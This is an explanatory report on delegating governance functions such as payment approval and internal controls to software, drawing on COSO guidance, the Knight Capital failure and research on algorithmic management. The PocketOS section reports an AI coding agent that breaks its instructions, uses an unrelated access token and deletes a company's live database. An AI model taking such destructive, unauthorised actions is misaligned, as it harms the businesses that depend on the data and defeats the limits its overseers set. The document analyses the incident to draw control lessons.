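# Delegating governance functions to software, and who remains in control

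## What does it mean to hand a governance function to software?

A governance function is a task that directs, limits or checks what an organisation does, such as approving payments, auditing accounts, monitoring staff or deciding benefit claims. People used to do nearly all of this work, but companies and public bodies now give a growing share of it to automated systems, meaning software that produces or carries out a decision. Some of these systems follow fixed rules, some use a statistical model, and others are AI agents, which plan and take several steps themselves, using other software.

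*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide for company boards, divides governance into control and monitoring. Control consists of management's powers to delegate and instruct, and monitoring lets managers and directors know what their subordinates are doing. Software can take over parts of both, which raises the question of whether the people at the top still control the result. That question is easier to answer for a particular case.

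### An invoice, before and after

Suppose a company orders 100 valves at €40 each. The valves arrive, followed by an invoice for €4,000. A clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, finds that all three agree, and passes the invoice to a manager. The company pays only after the manager approves it. The clerk's comparison, which accountants call a three-way match, keeps the company from paying for goods that nobody ordered or that never arrived.

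The match and the approval are both governance functions. They are part of the company's internal control, the process that its board, managers and staff run to give reasonable assurance that operations, reporting and compliance meet their objectives. This definition follows the COSO framework, a standard reference for auditors.

Now the company installs software that reads each invoice and looks up the order and the delivery record. If the quantity agrees and the price is no more than 2 per cent above the order, the software pays on the due date. Otherwise it puts the invoice in a queue for the clerk. Here the limit is €4,080, so the software pays an invoice for €4,060 but queues one for €4,200. The manager sees neither, unless the clerk asks about the one in the queue.

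This is delegation, which means giving a person or system a task together with some power to decide how it comes out. Caetano and colleagues do not use the word in its legal sense, in which a delegate receives the legal authority of the original decision maker, because an algorithm is not a legal subject. The company has given the software the work and the practical effect of the manager's signature, but no legal standing.

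### Fixed rules, advice and action

The matching software applies a fixed rule. Someone chose the 2 per cent figure, and that choice determines the outcome for any given invoice, so the software has almost no discretion. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, still includes systems that run on predefined rules in its definition of automated decision-making.

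Software can also advise. Suppose a statistical model trained on past frauds scores each invoice and recommends paying or holding it, while the clerk decides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates four stages that are easy to confuse in this example. An 80 per cent chance that the invoice is false is a prediction, and "hold it" is a recommendation. The clerk's choice to hold it is the decision, and blocking the transfer is the execution. Advisory software predicts and recommends but leaves the decision to a person.

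On paper, then, the company has delegated only preparation, but the EDPS is sceptical of that reading. A recommendation already contains choices, such as which data matter and what to infer from them, and a clerk who accepts it mainly because a machine produced it adds nothing. The EDPS wants organisations whose staff rely heavily on such advice to presume automation and to oversee the tool as if it ran alone, though it does not treat every advisory tool as an automated decision-maker.

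At the far end of the range, the software both decides and acts. An AI agent receives the €4,200 invoice, searches the company's mail, finds a notice of a price rise, judges it genuine, amends the order and pays. Nobody wrote a rule for that sequence. The payment looks the same to the supplier as one from the matching software, and no employee checks either one. But a person could have worked out beforehand what the matching software would do with the invoice, because it follows a fixed rule.

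The reasons for delegating are mostly ordinary. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), lists consistent decisions, efficiency and lower cost among the usual commercial aims. Speed alone can be reason enough. The ride-hailing company Grab told the PDPC that it makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. If a person needed ten seconds for each, more than 800 people would have to work simultaneously without a break to keep up.

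Consistency matters because the human process is a weaker benchmark than its defenders tend to assume. A clerk may approve a request late on a Friday that they would query on a Monday. Caetano and colleagues, who are wary of AI decisions, concede that human decisions often show bias and noise (different answers to cases that deserve the same one), and that an organisation that never measures these does not know how good its decisions are.

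Software can also keep a complete record by logging every comparison it makes, whereas a signature shows only that somebody signed. But a log of events doesn't give the reasons for a decision, and Caetano and colleagues warn that auditors who are used to asking people for those reasons may find little to question in an automated system.

### In, on and over the loop

A company that delegates a governance function to software can still have human oversight, meaning people assigned to monitor the system and intervene to reduce harm. The usual terms describe these people's position relative to a loop, the repeating cycle in which the system takes in a case and produces a result.

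A human in the loop approves each case. The software prepares the payment but sends it only after the manager approves it. A human on the loop monitors the software and steps in when necessary. The software sends payments automatically at five o'clock, and a clerk who watches the list can stop one before then. A human over the loop sets the aims and reviews the totals, like a finance director who chooses the 2 per cent tolerance and reads a monthly summary.

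Darapaneni and colleagues identify a typical failure for each position. Approving every case gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and at high volume it becomes rubber-stamping, which is approval without an assessment that could have led to a different result. In their hypothetical example, a reviewer at a lender receives about 300 proposals a day from an AI agent, which leaves 96 seconds for each over eight hours with no break. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing totals works at any volume but reveals harm to an individual late.

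Reading the totals has its own advantage, however. Suppose the valve supplier overcharges by 1.5 per cent every time. No invoice breaches the tolerance, and a clerk who noticed one overcharge would be unlikely to make a phone call over €60. But a thousand such invoices cost the company €60,000, and the person reading the totals is best placed to notice.

Writers define these terms differently, so a promise of "a human in the loop" may mean several things. The PDPC treats "on" and "over" as the same position, and adds "out of the loop" for systems like Grab's, where no one can override a decision as it happens. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a set of definitions from the European Union's expert group on AI, describes "in the loop" as being able to intervene in every decision cycle, which is looser than requiring a human's approval. It also includes a "human in command", who oversees the system's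 overall activity and can decide when and how to use it.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the payment doesn't go out, the person is in the loop, even if approving payments has become routine. If it goes out unless the person stops it, the person is on the loop. They also count periodic review and setting limits in advance as on-the-loop roles. An auditor who reviews last week's payments can change next week's tolerance but can't stop the payments already made. The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. The same manager may have to approve invoices above €10,000, be able to stop smaller ones, and set the limits for both.

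### Levels of automation

Engineers used a finer scale long before the current interest in AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of underwater machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) turned the scale into a method for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. The scale runs as follows, with the invoice process added as an illustration.

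| Level | What the computer does | In the invoice process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The clerk compares the papers by hand |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists pay, part-pay, query, hold and reject |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists pay and query |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends payment |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The payment leaves after the manager clicks |
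| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The payment leaves at five unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The payment leaves and the clerk receives a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The clerk has to look the payment up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects the case for notice | The clerk hears only of payments that the software flags |
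| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The clerk receives no notice and has no way to step in |

The "types" in the title are four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A company can set a different level of automation for each. It might let software read and compare every invoice on its own, yet keep the choice to pay at level 5. A single label such as "80 per cent automated" doesn't show these differences. Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it. For example, a clerk who once matched every invoice now handles only the unusual ones.

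The scale has one weakness that bears directly on control. Baum and Laux observe that it treats the step from level 5 to level 6 as just another increment, although the person's role changes in kind, from approving an action to being able to stop it. If the manager is on holiday, the company pays nobody at level 5 and everybody at level 6.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a newer scale, with five levels defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs every action. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs consent. An observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch.

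Approval is harder to interpret with an agent than with an invoice, because one approval may cover many steps. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of such agents, points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in carrying it out. A manager who agrees to "settle this month's valve invoices" does not see the account number that the agent then enters. To address this, Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents asks organisations both to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data in advance, and to define checkpoints at which a person must approve, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*.

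### Five powers

These schemes mostly describe one person and one system. In a real organisation, control includes at least five powers that different people may hold: writing the rule, deciding the case, overriding the decision, switching the system off, and answering for the result.

In the invoice company, a different party can hold each of these roles. The software vendor shipped the product with a 2 per cent tolerance and nobody changed it, so the vendor in effect wrote the rule. The software decides each case. The clerk can override it, meaning replace or block its output in a particular case, but in practice does so only for invoices in the queue. The IT department can switch the system off, but the clerk cannot. The finance director answers to the board and the auditors. When the €4,060 invoice turns out to be an overcharge, all of these people can truthfully say they never saw it.

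When software learns its rules from data, even the power to write those rules is split. In the arrangement Caetano and colleagues describe, managers state an objective, developers translate it into a precise form, and the system derives the detailed rules and applies them. A manager may have asked for fewer late payments without ever seeing the pattern that determines which invoices are delayed.

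Dividing the powers can be reasonable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A radiologist who spots a wrong output overrides it and corrects the report. A clinical safety officer reviews the pattern of errors, a governance committee restricts the AI to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead can suspend its use. The committee and the clinical lead exercise institutional oversight, meaning control over whether and how the hospital uses the system. This split makes sense because the radiologist can check the individual scan, while the committee can see the pattern of errors across scans. The invoice company's split is worse mainly because nobody chose it.

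Responsibility for the result is the power, or burden, that shifts least. The PDPC's framework assumes that organisations remain responsible for the quality and safety of their products and services whether or not they use AI. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that a reviewer's approval does not shift accountability from the lender to the reviewer, though they add that no court has yet apportioned responsibility between the two. An organisation can therefore keep all of the liability while the people who bear it gradually lose the other four powers. Economists make a related distinction between formal authority (the recognised right to make a decision) and real authority (effective influence over what is decided).

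### Two meanings of "locus of control"

In the study of organisations, the locus of control is where a decision is actually determined. For the €4,060 invoice, that is the tolerance setting, regardless of who approves payments on the organisation chart.

Psychologists also use "locus of control" to describe a belief. Julian Rotter published a questionnaire in 1966 that measured how far people expect outcomes to depend on their own actions (an internal locus) or on luck, fate and powerful others (an external one). Those expectations may be wrong about the organisation. A clerk who empties the queue every day may feel firmly in charge of payments, although most invoices never enter the queue. Another clerk may assume that the system can't be overruled and leave a working stop button alone. The EDPS describes operators who hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences if the system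 later proves right. When a clerk holds back for that reason, the system's decision on the payment stands, as it would if the clerk had no power to override it.

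## What changes when internal controls move from people into software?

The three-way match in the invoice company is one of many controls, and the COSO framework, the source of the definition of internal control, describes how such controls fit together. COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint body of five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Its 2013 framework divides internal control into five components and 17 principles. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies them to AI that produces text, images or code.

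| Component | Principles | In the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Five, on integrity, board oversight, lines of authority, competence and accountability | A clerk can query a director's favourite supplier without fear |
| Risk assessment | Four, on objectives, risks, fraud and significant change | Managers ask how money could leave wrongly, for example through a fake supplier |
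| Control activities | Three, on choosing controls, general controls over technology, and policies | The clerk matches the papers and the manager approves |
| Information and communication | Three, on using good information and sharing it inside and outside | The warehouse sends the delivery note to the clerk |
| Monitoring activities | Two, on evaluating controls and reporting deficiencies | Internal auditors recheck old payments and report problems |

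The framework doesn't prescribe any technology, so it applies whether a person or a language model approves a company's payments. But moving approvals into software changes who designs them, who runs them, what evidence they leave, how an auditor tests them and how they fail.

### One payment approval, three ways

In the manual version, the finance director designs the control by writing it into a policy. The clerk and the manager carry it out, leaving a signature and a set of papers. The company also bars whoever adds a supplier to its records from approving payments to that supplier. This is segregation of duties, which means splitting a task so that no single person or system can both commit and conceal an error or fraud.

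An auditor can't see how carefully the manager read each invoice, so she takes a sample of paid invoices and repeats the match on each. If the manager wrongly approves 5 per cent of invoices, there is about a 28 per cent chance that a sample of 25 will contain no bad approvals. The auditor needs a sample of about 60 to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. People also make mistakes unevenly over time. A manager may check carefully for eleven months and then sign a whole stack without checking on the afternoon before a holiday, so a clean sample from March is weak evidence about December.

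With the matching software, the finance department and the vendor's developers share responsibility for designing the control. The software runs it and logs each comparison. The auditor reads the settings and then tests one invoice on each path. The software should pay an invoice for €4,060 and queue one for €4,200, one with no order, and one with a short delivery. Software applies its rule consistently, whereas a person might get careless before a holiday, but a mistake in the rule affects every case it covers. If the developers forgot to compare new invoices with old ones, the software will pay twice every time a supplier sends the same invoice twice.

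Suppose the company replaces the fixed rule with a generative model. The model checks whether the invoice, the order and any related e-mails match, and produces a confidence score. The system pays the invoice if the score exceeds a threshold and otherwise sends it to the clerk. The vendor did much of the design when it trained the model. The company's staff write the instructions (the prompt), choose which records the model can search, and set the threshold.

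COSO wants companies to keep the prompts, inputs, outputs, sources, model version and any confidence scores as evidence. The auditor can then test the model on invoices whose correct treatment she already knows, repeat that test over time, and redo some of the model's live matches by hand.

This kind of control often fails by giving a plausible answer after circumstances have changed. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a model records expenses before the bills arrive, based on each supplier's past invoices. When one supplier switches from monthly to quarterly billing, the model does not detect the change and leaves the monthly expense out of the accounts. Staff catch the omission only in their month-end review.

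### Why one test can be enough

An auditor can test a fixed automated control once and then rely on it, but it would be reckless to do the same with a manager's signature. The automated rule has only a few paths, and the software takes the same path whenever the relevant inputs are the same, so one test per path is enough whether there are ten invoices or a million. This holds only while the program and its settings stay as they were when tested.

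The auditor also has to test the controls that prevent unauthorised changes to automated controls. Access controls determine who can alter the software or its settings, and change controls require somebody to test and approve each alteration before it takes effect. If a developer can raise a payment check's tolerance from 2 to 20 per cent on Tuesday and restore it on Friday, a test on Monday doesn't show whether Wednesday's payments were checked properly. Accountants call access and change controls IT general controls because they protect every automated control that runs on the same systems.

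People still do much of the work when internal controls move into software. *Internal IT Control Systems and Global Regulation of Organizations* (Bernroider, 2021) describes a technology company with over 5,000 employees that had to satisfy the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law against corporate fraud. The company had more than 100 IT general controls, counting each system's version of a control separately, and more than 50 people to carry them out. The second round of research alone included 95 sessions of operational tests. Automating an approval means the manager no longer has to sign, but somebody has to maintain and test the controls that make the automation trustworthy.

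The reasoning behind the single test does not hold for a probabilistic model. Nobody wrote the model's rule as a list of paths that an auditor could work through. The model may give different answers for the same invoice on different runs. Even if the company removes that variation, a new layout or an odd phrase in an e-mail can change the result, and tests on other invoices may not reveal this. The vendor may also update the model while the company changes nothing, so the company's change controls could miss the update.

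In another of COSO's cases, a model that extracts clauses from contracts does well on clean PDFs and much worse on scanned faxes. If it misread a quarter of all faxes and the test set contained only three, there would be a 42 per cent chance of it reading all three correctly. The overall accuracy figure could then look excellent even though the control is unfit for faxes.

Deloitte's summary, *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, describes the required change as a move from assurance at one point in time to continuous monitoring. COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may also need to change, from a single pass or fail to tolerance ranges for accuracy, bias and data leakage. Setting a tolerance means that somebody agrees to some errors in advance. If the tolerance is one wrong payment in 100 and a model pays one invoice in 200 wrongly,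 the control is performing acceptably, whereas an auditor records an exception when a manager pays a single unmatched invoice.

### What COSO asks companies to do

COSO released the guidance on 23 February 2026. It sorts uses of generative AI into eight types by what the AI does, from extracting data to carrying out multi-step tasks as an agent, and suggests controls for each. It also tells companies to ask first whether generative AI is the right tool, because a fixed rule may be more reliable and less risky. A fixed rule is probably better for the valve invoices, which need little more than arithmetic.

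The guidance treats every output as a claim that needs validation. If the model matches an invoice to an order, the company should look for evidence of the match in proportion to the risk. Occasional sampling may be enough for small, reversible payments, but the company should check a large transfer to a new supplier against the original documents before sending the money.

Each tool also needs a named owner who is responsible for its objectives, risks and controls. COSO adds that owners must have the authority to make changes as well as accountability for the outcome. In the invoice company, the finance director answers for the software but only the IT department can switch it off, so listing the director as owner in a register wouldn't give them the authority they need.

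COSO also distinguishes between reliance and non-reliance, which determines how much evidence a company must keep. Management relies on an AI system when it uses the system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting works. In COSO's example, AI matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and management reviews and approves the posting using only the AI output. This counts as reliance even though a person approves the posting. In the non-reliance example, the AI suggests matches, but the person responsible for the control repeats the matching on all the items or a sample and documents the review.

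A signature therefore doesn't show that a person has independently checked the AI's work. A company that relies on the output has to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain its sampling, and show how it resolved exceptions. A company that doesn't rely on it may keep proportionately less documentation. But repeating the matches takes up the staff time that the company bought the AI to save, while approving the AI's answer takes seconds. A busy department therefore has a reason to gradually start relying on the AI without updating its documentation.

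Segregation of duties also changes. COSO wants companies to separate the ability to configure the AI from the authority to approve or review its outputs. In a manual process, a dishonest clerk might invent a supplier and approve its invoices. With an AI control, she could instead edit the prompt so that the model accepts invoices without a delivery note. If she also reviews the model's output, she can let the resulting payments through.

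### The threshold is the approval

In one of COSO's examples, an AI agent reconciles accounts and posts an entry automatically only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the entry triggers no policy exception. All other entries go to a person. Any change to the threshold needs approval from several parties, a log entry, sampling afterwards to confirm accuracy, and regular monitoring of the model's behaviour.

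The threshold needs this much procedure because changing it can affect many payments. Suppose the invoice company receives 10,000 invoices a month, and the model scores 8,000 above 0.95 and 1,200 between 0.90 and 0.95. With the threshold at 0.95, clerks check the 2,000 invoices that score lower, which takes about 167 hours at five minutes each. If somebody lowers the threshold to 0.90, the clerks save 100 hours a month, and the system pays 1,200 more invoices that no employee has looked at.

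If 3 per cent of those 1,200 invoices are wrong, the company makes 36 additional bad payments a month. No manager approved any of them individually. The person who changed the threshold in effect approved all 1,200 invoices before they arrived.

The change might still be sensible, because a hundred hours of work costs money and the clerks might have missed some of the 36 anyway. But it is a decision about which payments to make. If a company treats it as a technical setting, it hands payment approval to whoever administers the software.

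The people who set the threshold can also misread the score. A confidence of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean that 95 per cent of such matches are correct. To measure the actual error rate, the company can take past invoices that scored between 0.90 and 0.95, redo the matches by hand and count the errors. It should repeat this check when the model changes, because the same score may then correspond to a different error rate.

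COSO lists "threshold creep" among the risks of automated transaction processing. A long queue annoys clerks and suppliers every day, while a bad payment may take months to surface, so staff usually face more pressure to lower the threshold than to raise it. Requiring several people to agree to a change prevents one frustrated manager from lowering the threshold alone to clear the queue. Sampling transactions after each change then lets the people who agreed to it see its effects.

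### When the rule comes from the law

A payment tolerance is mostly up to the company. But when a company uses software to comply with the law, the person who chooses the number is interpreting a legal duty. Kenneth Bamberger argues this in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), an article about the automated systems that firms use to manage risk and follow regulations. Caroline Bradley's review in the law journal Jotwell sets out the main steps of his argument.

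Regulators sometimes choose broad principles over detailed rules. To turn those principles into something a computer can apply, programmers have to make choices about what the law means. Suppose a regulation tells banks to investigate payments that are unusual for the customer, and a programmer writes a rule that flags any payment more than three times the customer's average. A customer who suddenly starts sending dozens of small payments abroad would never trigger the rule, even though the regulation covers her payments.

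Bamberger also argues that the different kinds of experts who build these systems communicate imperfectly, so managers may not fully understand how the software has altered the law they are applying. The process is private and opaque, unlike the public process of making regulations. He objects to leaving legal interpretation to "private third-parties invisible to regulators" and concludes that the resulting risk management systems are themselves a source of risk. His remedies include increasing transparency, improving regulators' technical expertise, and recognising the importance of human judgement.

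Packin (2018), in *Regtech, Compliance and Technology Judgement Rule*, similarly warns that compliance technology can hinder good judgement and apply altered interpretations of the law, but also expects large benefits from carefully designed systems. According to NYU's *Compliance Personnel*, compliance staff should see themselves as "architects and engineers" of such systems, and firms need to counteract the complacency that automation may cause.

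Bamberger is persuasive about who ends up making the choice, but it is less clear that leaving the choice to staff is better. A hundred bank clerks who each decide what "unusual" means are also interpreting the law, possibly in a hundred different ways, and a regulator would struggle to discover any of them. A coded rule is at least in one place, where an inspector with access can read it and object. That advantage shrinks if the bank uses a generative model to make the judgement, because no line of code then defines what counts as unusual.

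Companies need data to tell whether automated controls leave them with fewer weaknesses, because control frameworks don't establish this. Bernroider notes that CobiT, a widely used framework for IT controls, and similar systems draw on best-practice guidelines with limited empirical and theoretical support. COSO suggests measures that a company could use to find out, such as reversal and override rates. The company could redo the match on a random sample of payments from before and after the change and compare the error rates. Counting reported weaknesses would be less informative, since a company that stops rechecking its payments will also find fewer errors.

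### Knight Capital

A failure at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012 offers some evidence for both sides. Knight accounted for about 10 per cent of all trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, published its findings as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

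Knight used a program called SMARS to break up incoming orders and send the smaller orders to trading venues. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once the original order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders if it was switched back on, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

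In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight intended to delete the Power Peg code at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the installation, and no written procedure required such a check.

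Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of Knight staff, starting at about 8:01. The e-mails referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before trading began.

When the customer orders came in, the faulty code processed 212 of them and sent millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and a net short position (shares sold but not owned) of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost over $460 million.

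Senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight hadn't connected that limit to any control that could stop new orders. Its main risk monitor relied entirely on people to watch it. It didn't display the limits, so viewers had to know them already, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

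Knight's software followed fixed rules, so in principle one good test would have been enough for as long as the code stayed the same. Knight changed the code in 2005 without retesting it, and in 2012 it did not know that one server was running different code from the others. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the events. This supports the view that automated controls are reliable only if changes to the software are also well controlled.

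Yet human monitoring accounted for much of the failure that morning, and the SEC faulted Knight for having too little automation. At 1,500 trades a second, a person who had to diagnose the fault before acting was a poor safeguard. Knight could have had software compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, or block new orders once the firm reached a capital limit. Either control could have stopped the trading before anyone understood the cause.

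Knight also missed an earlier chance to review its controls. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the problem in that system but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Who must hold the controls

Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Brokers with direct access to exchanges must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits. They must regularly review whether the controls work, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

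The rule also requires a broker to have direct and exclusive control over its risk controls. A hedge fund that trades through a broker's connection to an exchange may want generous limits so that nothing delays its orders, but the broker has to pay if the fund can't. The rule keeps the broker from letting the fund set those limits. It also addresses part of Bamberger's worry about private third parties, because the broker must keep control of its risk limits even if someone else wrote the software.

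Exclusive control didn't help Knight much, however. Its staff could have disconnected SMARS without interference from any customer or vendor, but they lacked an automated limit, a clear picture of the problem and any guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Nor did the annual certification help. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that it contained no assurance that the controls actually complied. Knight's internal reviews had not considered whether it needed controls against a malfunction in SMARS.

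### The PocketOS deletion

Knight's program followed instructions that people had written but managed badly. An AI agent can choose an action that nobody specified, so the limits on what it can access matter more. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry records such a case on 24 April 2026, when an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor, which ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

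PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. To fix a problem with its login credentials, it decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token, a string of characters that gives a program access to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data, and the agent deleted the volume in nine seconds.

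The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to pick up cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token to particular operations or environments. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could create narrower tokens, including ones for a single project, but conceded that the setup process didn't make this choice obvious. Both agree that this token gave far more access than the work required.

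The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken, but an explanation that a model writes afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted. Crane's more useful conclusion is that instructions to a model are only advisory, and that tokens and interfaces have to enforce the limits. Accountants apply the same reasoning to people. A company that tells a clerk not to approve payments to suppliers she has added also withholds the permission to do so.

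Railway already had a control that could have prevented most of the harm. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Knight had a similar gap, with several checks on orders before they reached SMARS but too few on the orders that came out. According to Abdelwahab, Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions too, which gives customers time to undo a deletion by an agent.

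## Where does control sit in an organisation that uses algorithms?

Railway's engineers decided how long a customer has to undo a deletion, and they could change that period at any time. To that extent they control what happens to PocketOS's data, although they don't work for PocketOS. Scholars disagree about where control generally goes when software takes over a task. Some say it goes to the people who design the system, some that it stays with the employer, some that it passes to the software itself, and some that it goes to the staff who interpret the output for everyone else.

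### From caseworkers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) starts from Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, a public employee, such as a welfare worker or police officer, who deals with citizens directly and has substantial discretion over what they receive. Lipsky argued that such employees in effect make policy, because written rules never cover every situation. The paper describes how computers changed this discretion in two areas of Dutch government.

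Officials originally judged whether each applicant for a student grant was gifted enough and poor enough. They might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s and at first only stored records and printed decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. A computer that prints decision letters needs a fixed set of decisions, and those need a fixed set of facts about each student. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible, but they only pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected. From the late 1990s students increasingly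 entered their own data, so the typing jobs began to disappear too.

Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. Traffic fines went through a similar change. Before 1990, a speeding driver might deal with a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge, who could each consider the circumstances. Under the new system a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency's computers send out a fixed fine. A prosecutor could once reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law doesn't permit this.

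In this account, discretion passes to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who decide what a vague legal term will mean in the program. For example, the designers of the student finance system translated the travel expense rules into code in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Bamberger makes a similar point about compliance software in private firms.

Bovens and Zouridis don't regard the change as simply a loss. The computer can't look out of the window to see who came by car. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most of the remaining errors occurred where the system gave only partial support and staff relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suspect that the screen-level stage may be the worst of the three.

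Their evidence comes from one country and from agencies that handle huge numbers of similar cases under if-then rules. They leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Their cases also suggest that some of the discretion went to parliament, since a new law accompanied the switch both times, and the law itself fixed the fine regardless of the circumstances.

### The employer's instrument

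*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research from several disciplines, instead treats algorithms as a means by which employers control workers. It uses a framework from Richard Edwards, who argued in 1979 that employers direct, evaluate and discipline workers, and that workers resist. Algorithms serve each of the employer's three purposes in two ways, which the invoice clerk's job can illustrate.

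| Purpose | Mechanism | What the clerk might experience |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Restricting | The screen hides the supplier's history and offers only "pay" and "query" |
| Directing | Recommending | The screen suggests "pay" |
| Evaluating | Recording | The software times her work on each invoice |
| Evaluating | Rating | The software ranks her against the other clerks |
| Disciplining | Replacing | A low rank costs her the next shift, which goes to an agency worker |
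| Disciplining | Rewarding | A high rank earns her a bonus |

Long before they used algorithms, employers controlled work through rulebooks, job descriptions and the pace of the assembly line. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms can be more comprehensive, instantaneous, interactive and opaque than earlier workplace technology. A supervisor might review a clerk's work once a quarter, while software can rate her after every invoice without showing her how it calculated the rating.

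Workers push back through what Kellogg and colleagues call "algoactivism", which ranges from individual workarounds to organising on platforms and going to court. Suppose software times how long a clerk takes to process each invoice, and she discovers that the timer starts when she opens it. She can read the related e-mails first and appear faster than she is. Her managers then make staffing decisions using figures that she has partly shaped.

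This account rests on labour process theory, which assumes that managers have to control workers to get the most value from their labour. Kellogg and colleagues chose the theory to counterbalance management research that had mostly emphasised efficiency. It draws attention to things that a study of processing times would miss, but a review organised around it can't show how common each mechanism is or how often employers get what they want.

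Managers may lose control along with workers. *Algorithmic Management* describes three levels of automation that Wood developed from the work of Kellogg and colleagues. At the "conditional" level, managers intervene when the system prompts them. At the "high" level they don't need to intervene, and at the "full" level they can't. A supervisor at a fully automated company may have no more say over a clerk's rating than the clerk does.

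### Making the procedure and choosing the action

The designer of a payment rule and the person who approves a payment exercise different kinds of control. *Humans and Technology* (Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon, 2021) uses this difference to distinguish four forms of "conjoined agency", in which people and technology shape a routine together. The forms differ in whether people or technology develop the procedure, and in whether people or technology select the action in a particular case.

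| Form | Who develops the procedure | Who selects the action | In the invoice company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting | People | People | Software displays the papers side by side and the clerk decides |
| Arresting | People | Technology | Software pays any invoice within the 2 per cent tolerance |
| Augmenting | Technology | People | A model learns patterns of fraud and the clerk decides whether to pay |
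| Automating | Technology | Technology | A model learns the patterns and blocks payments itself |

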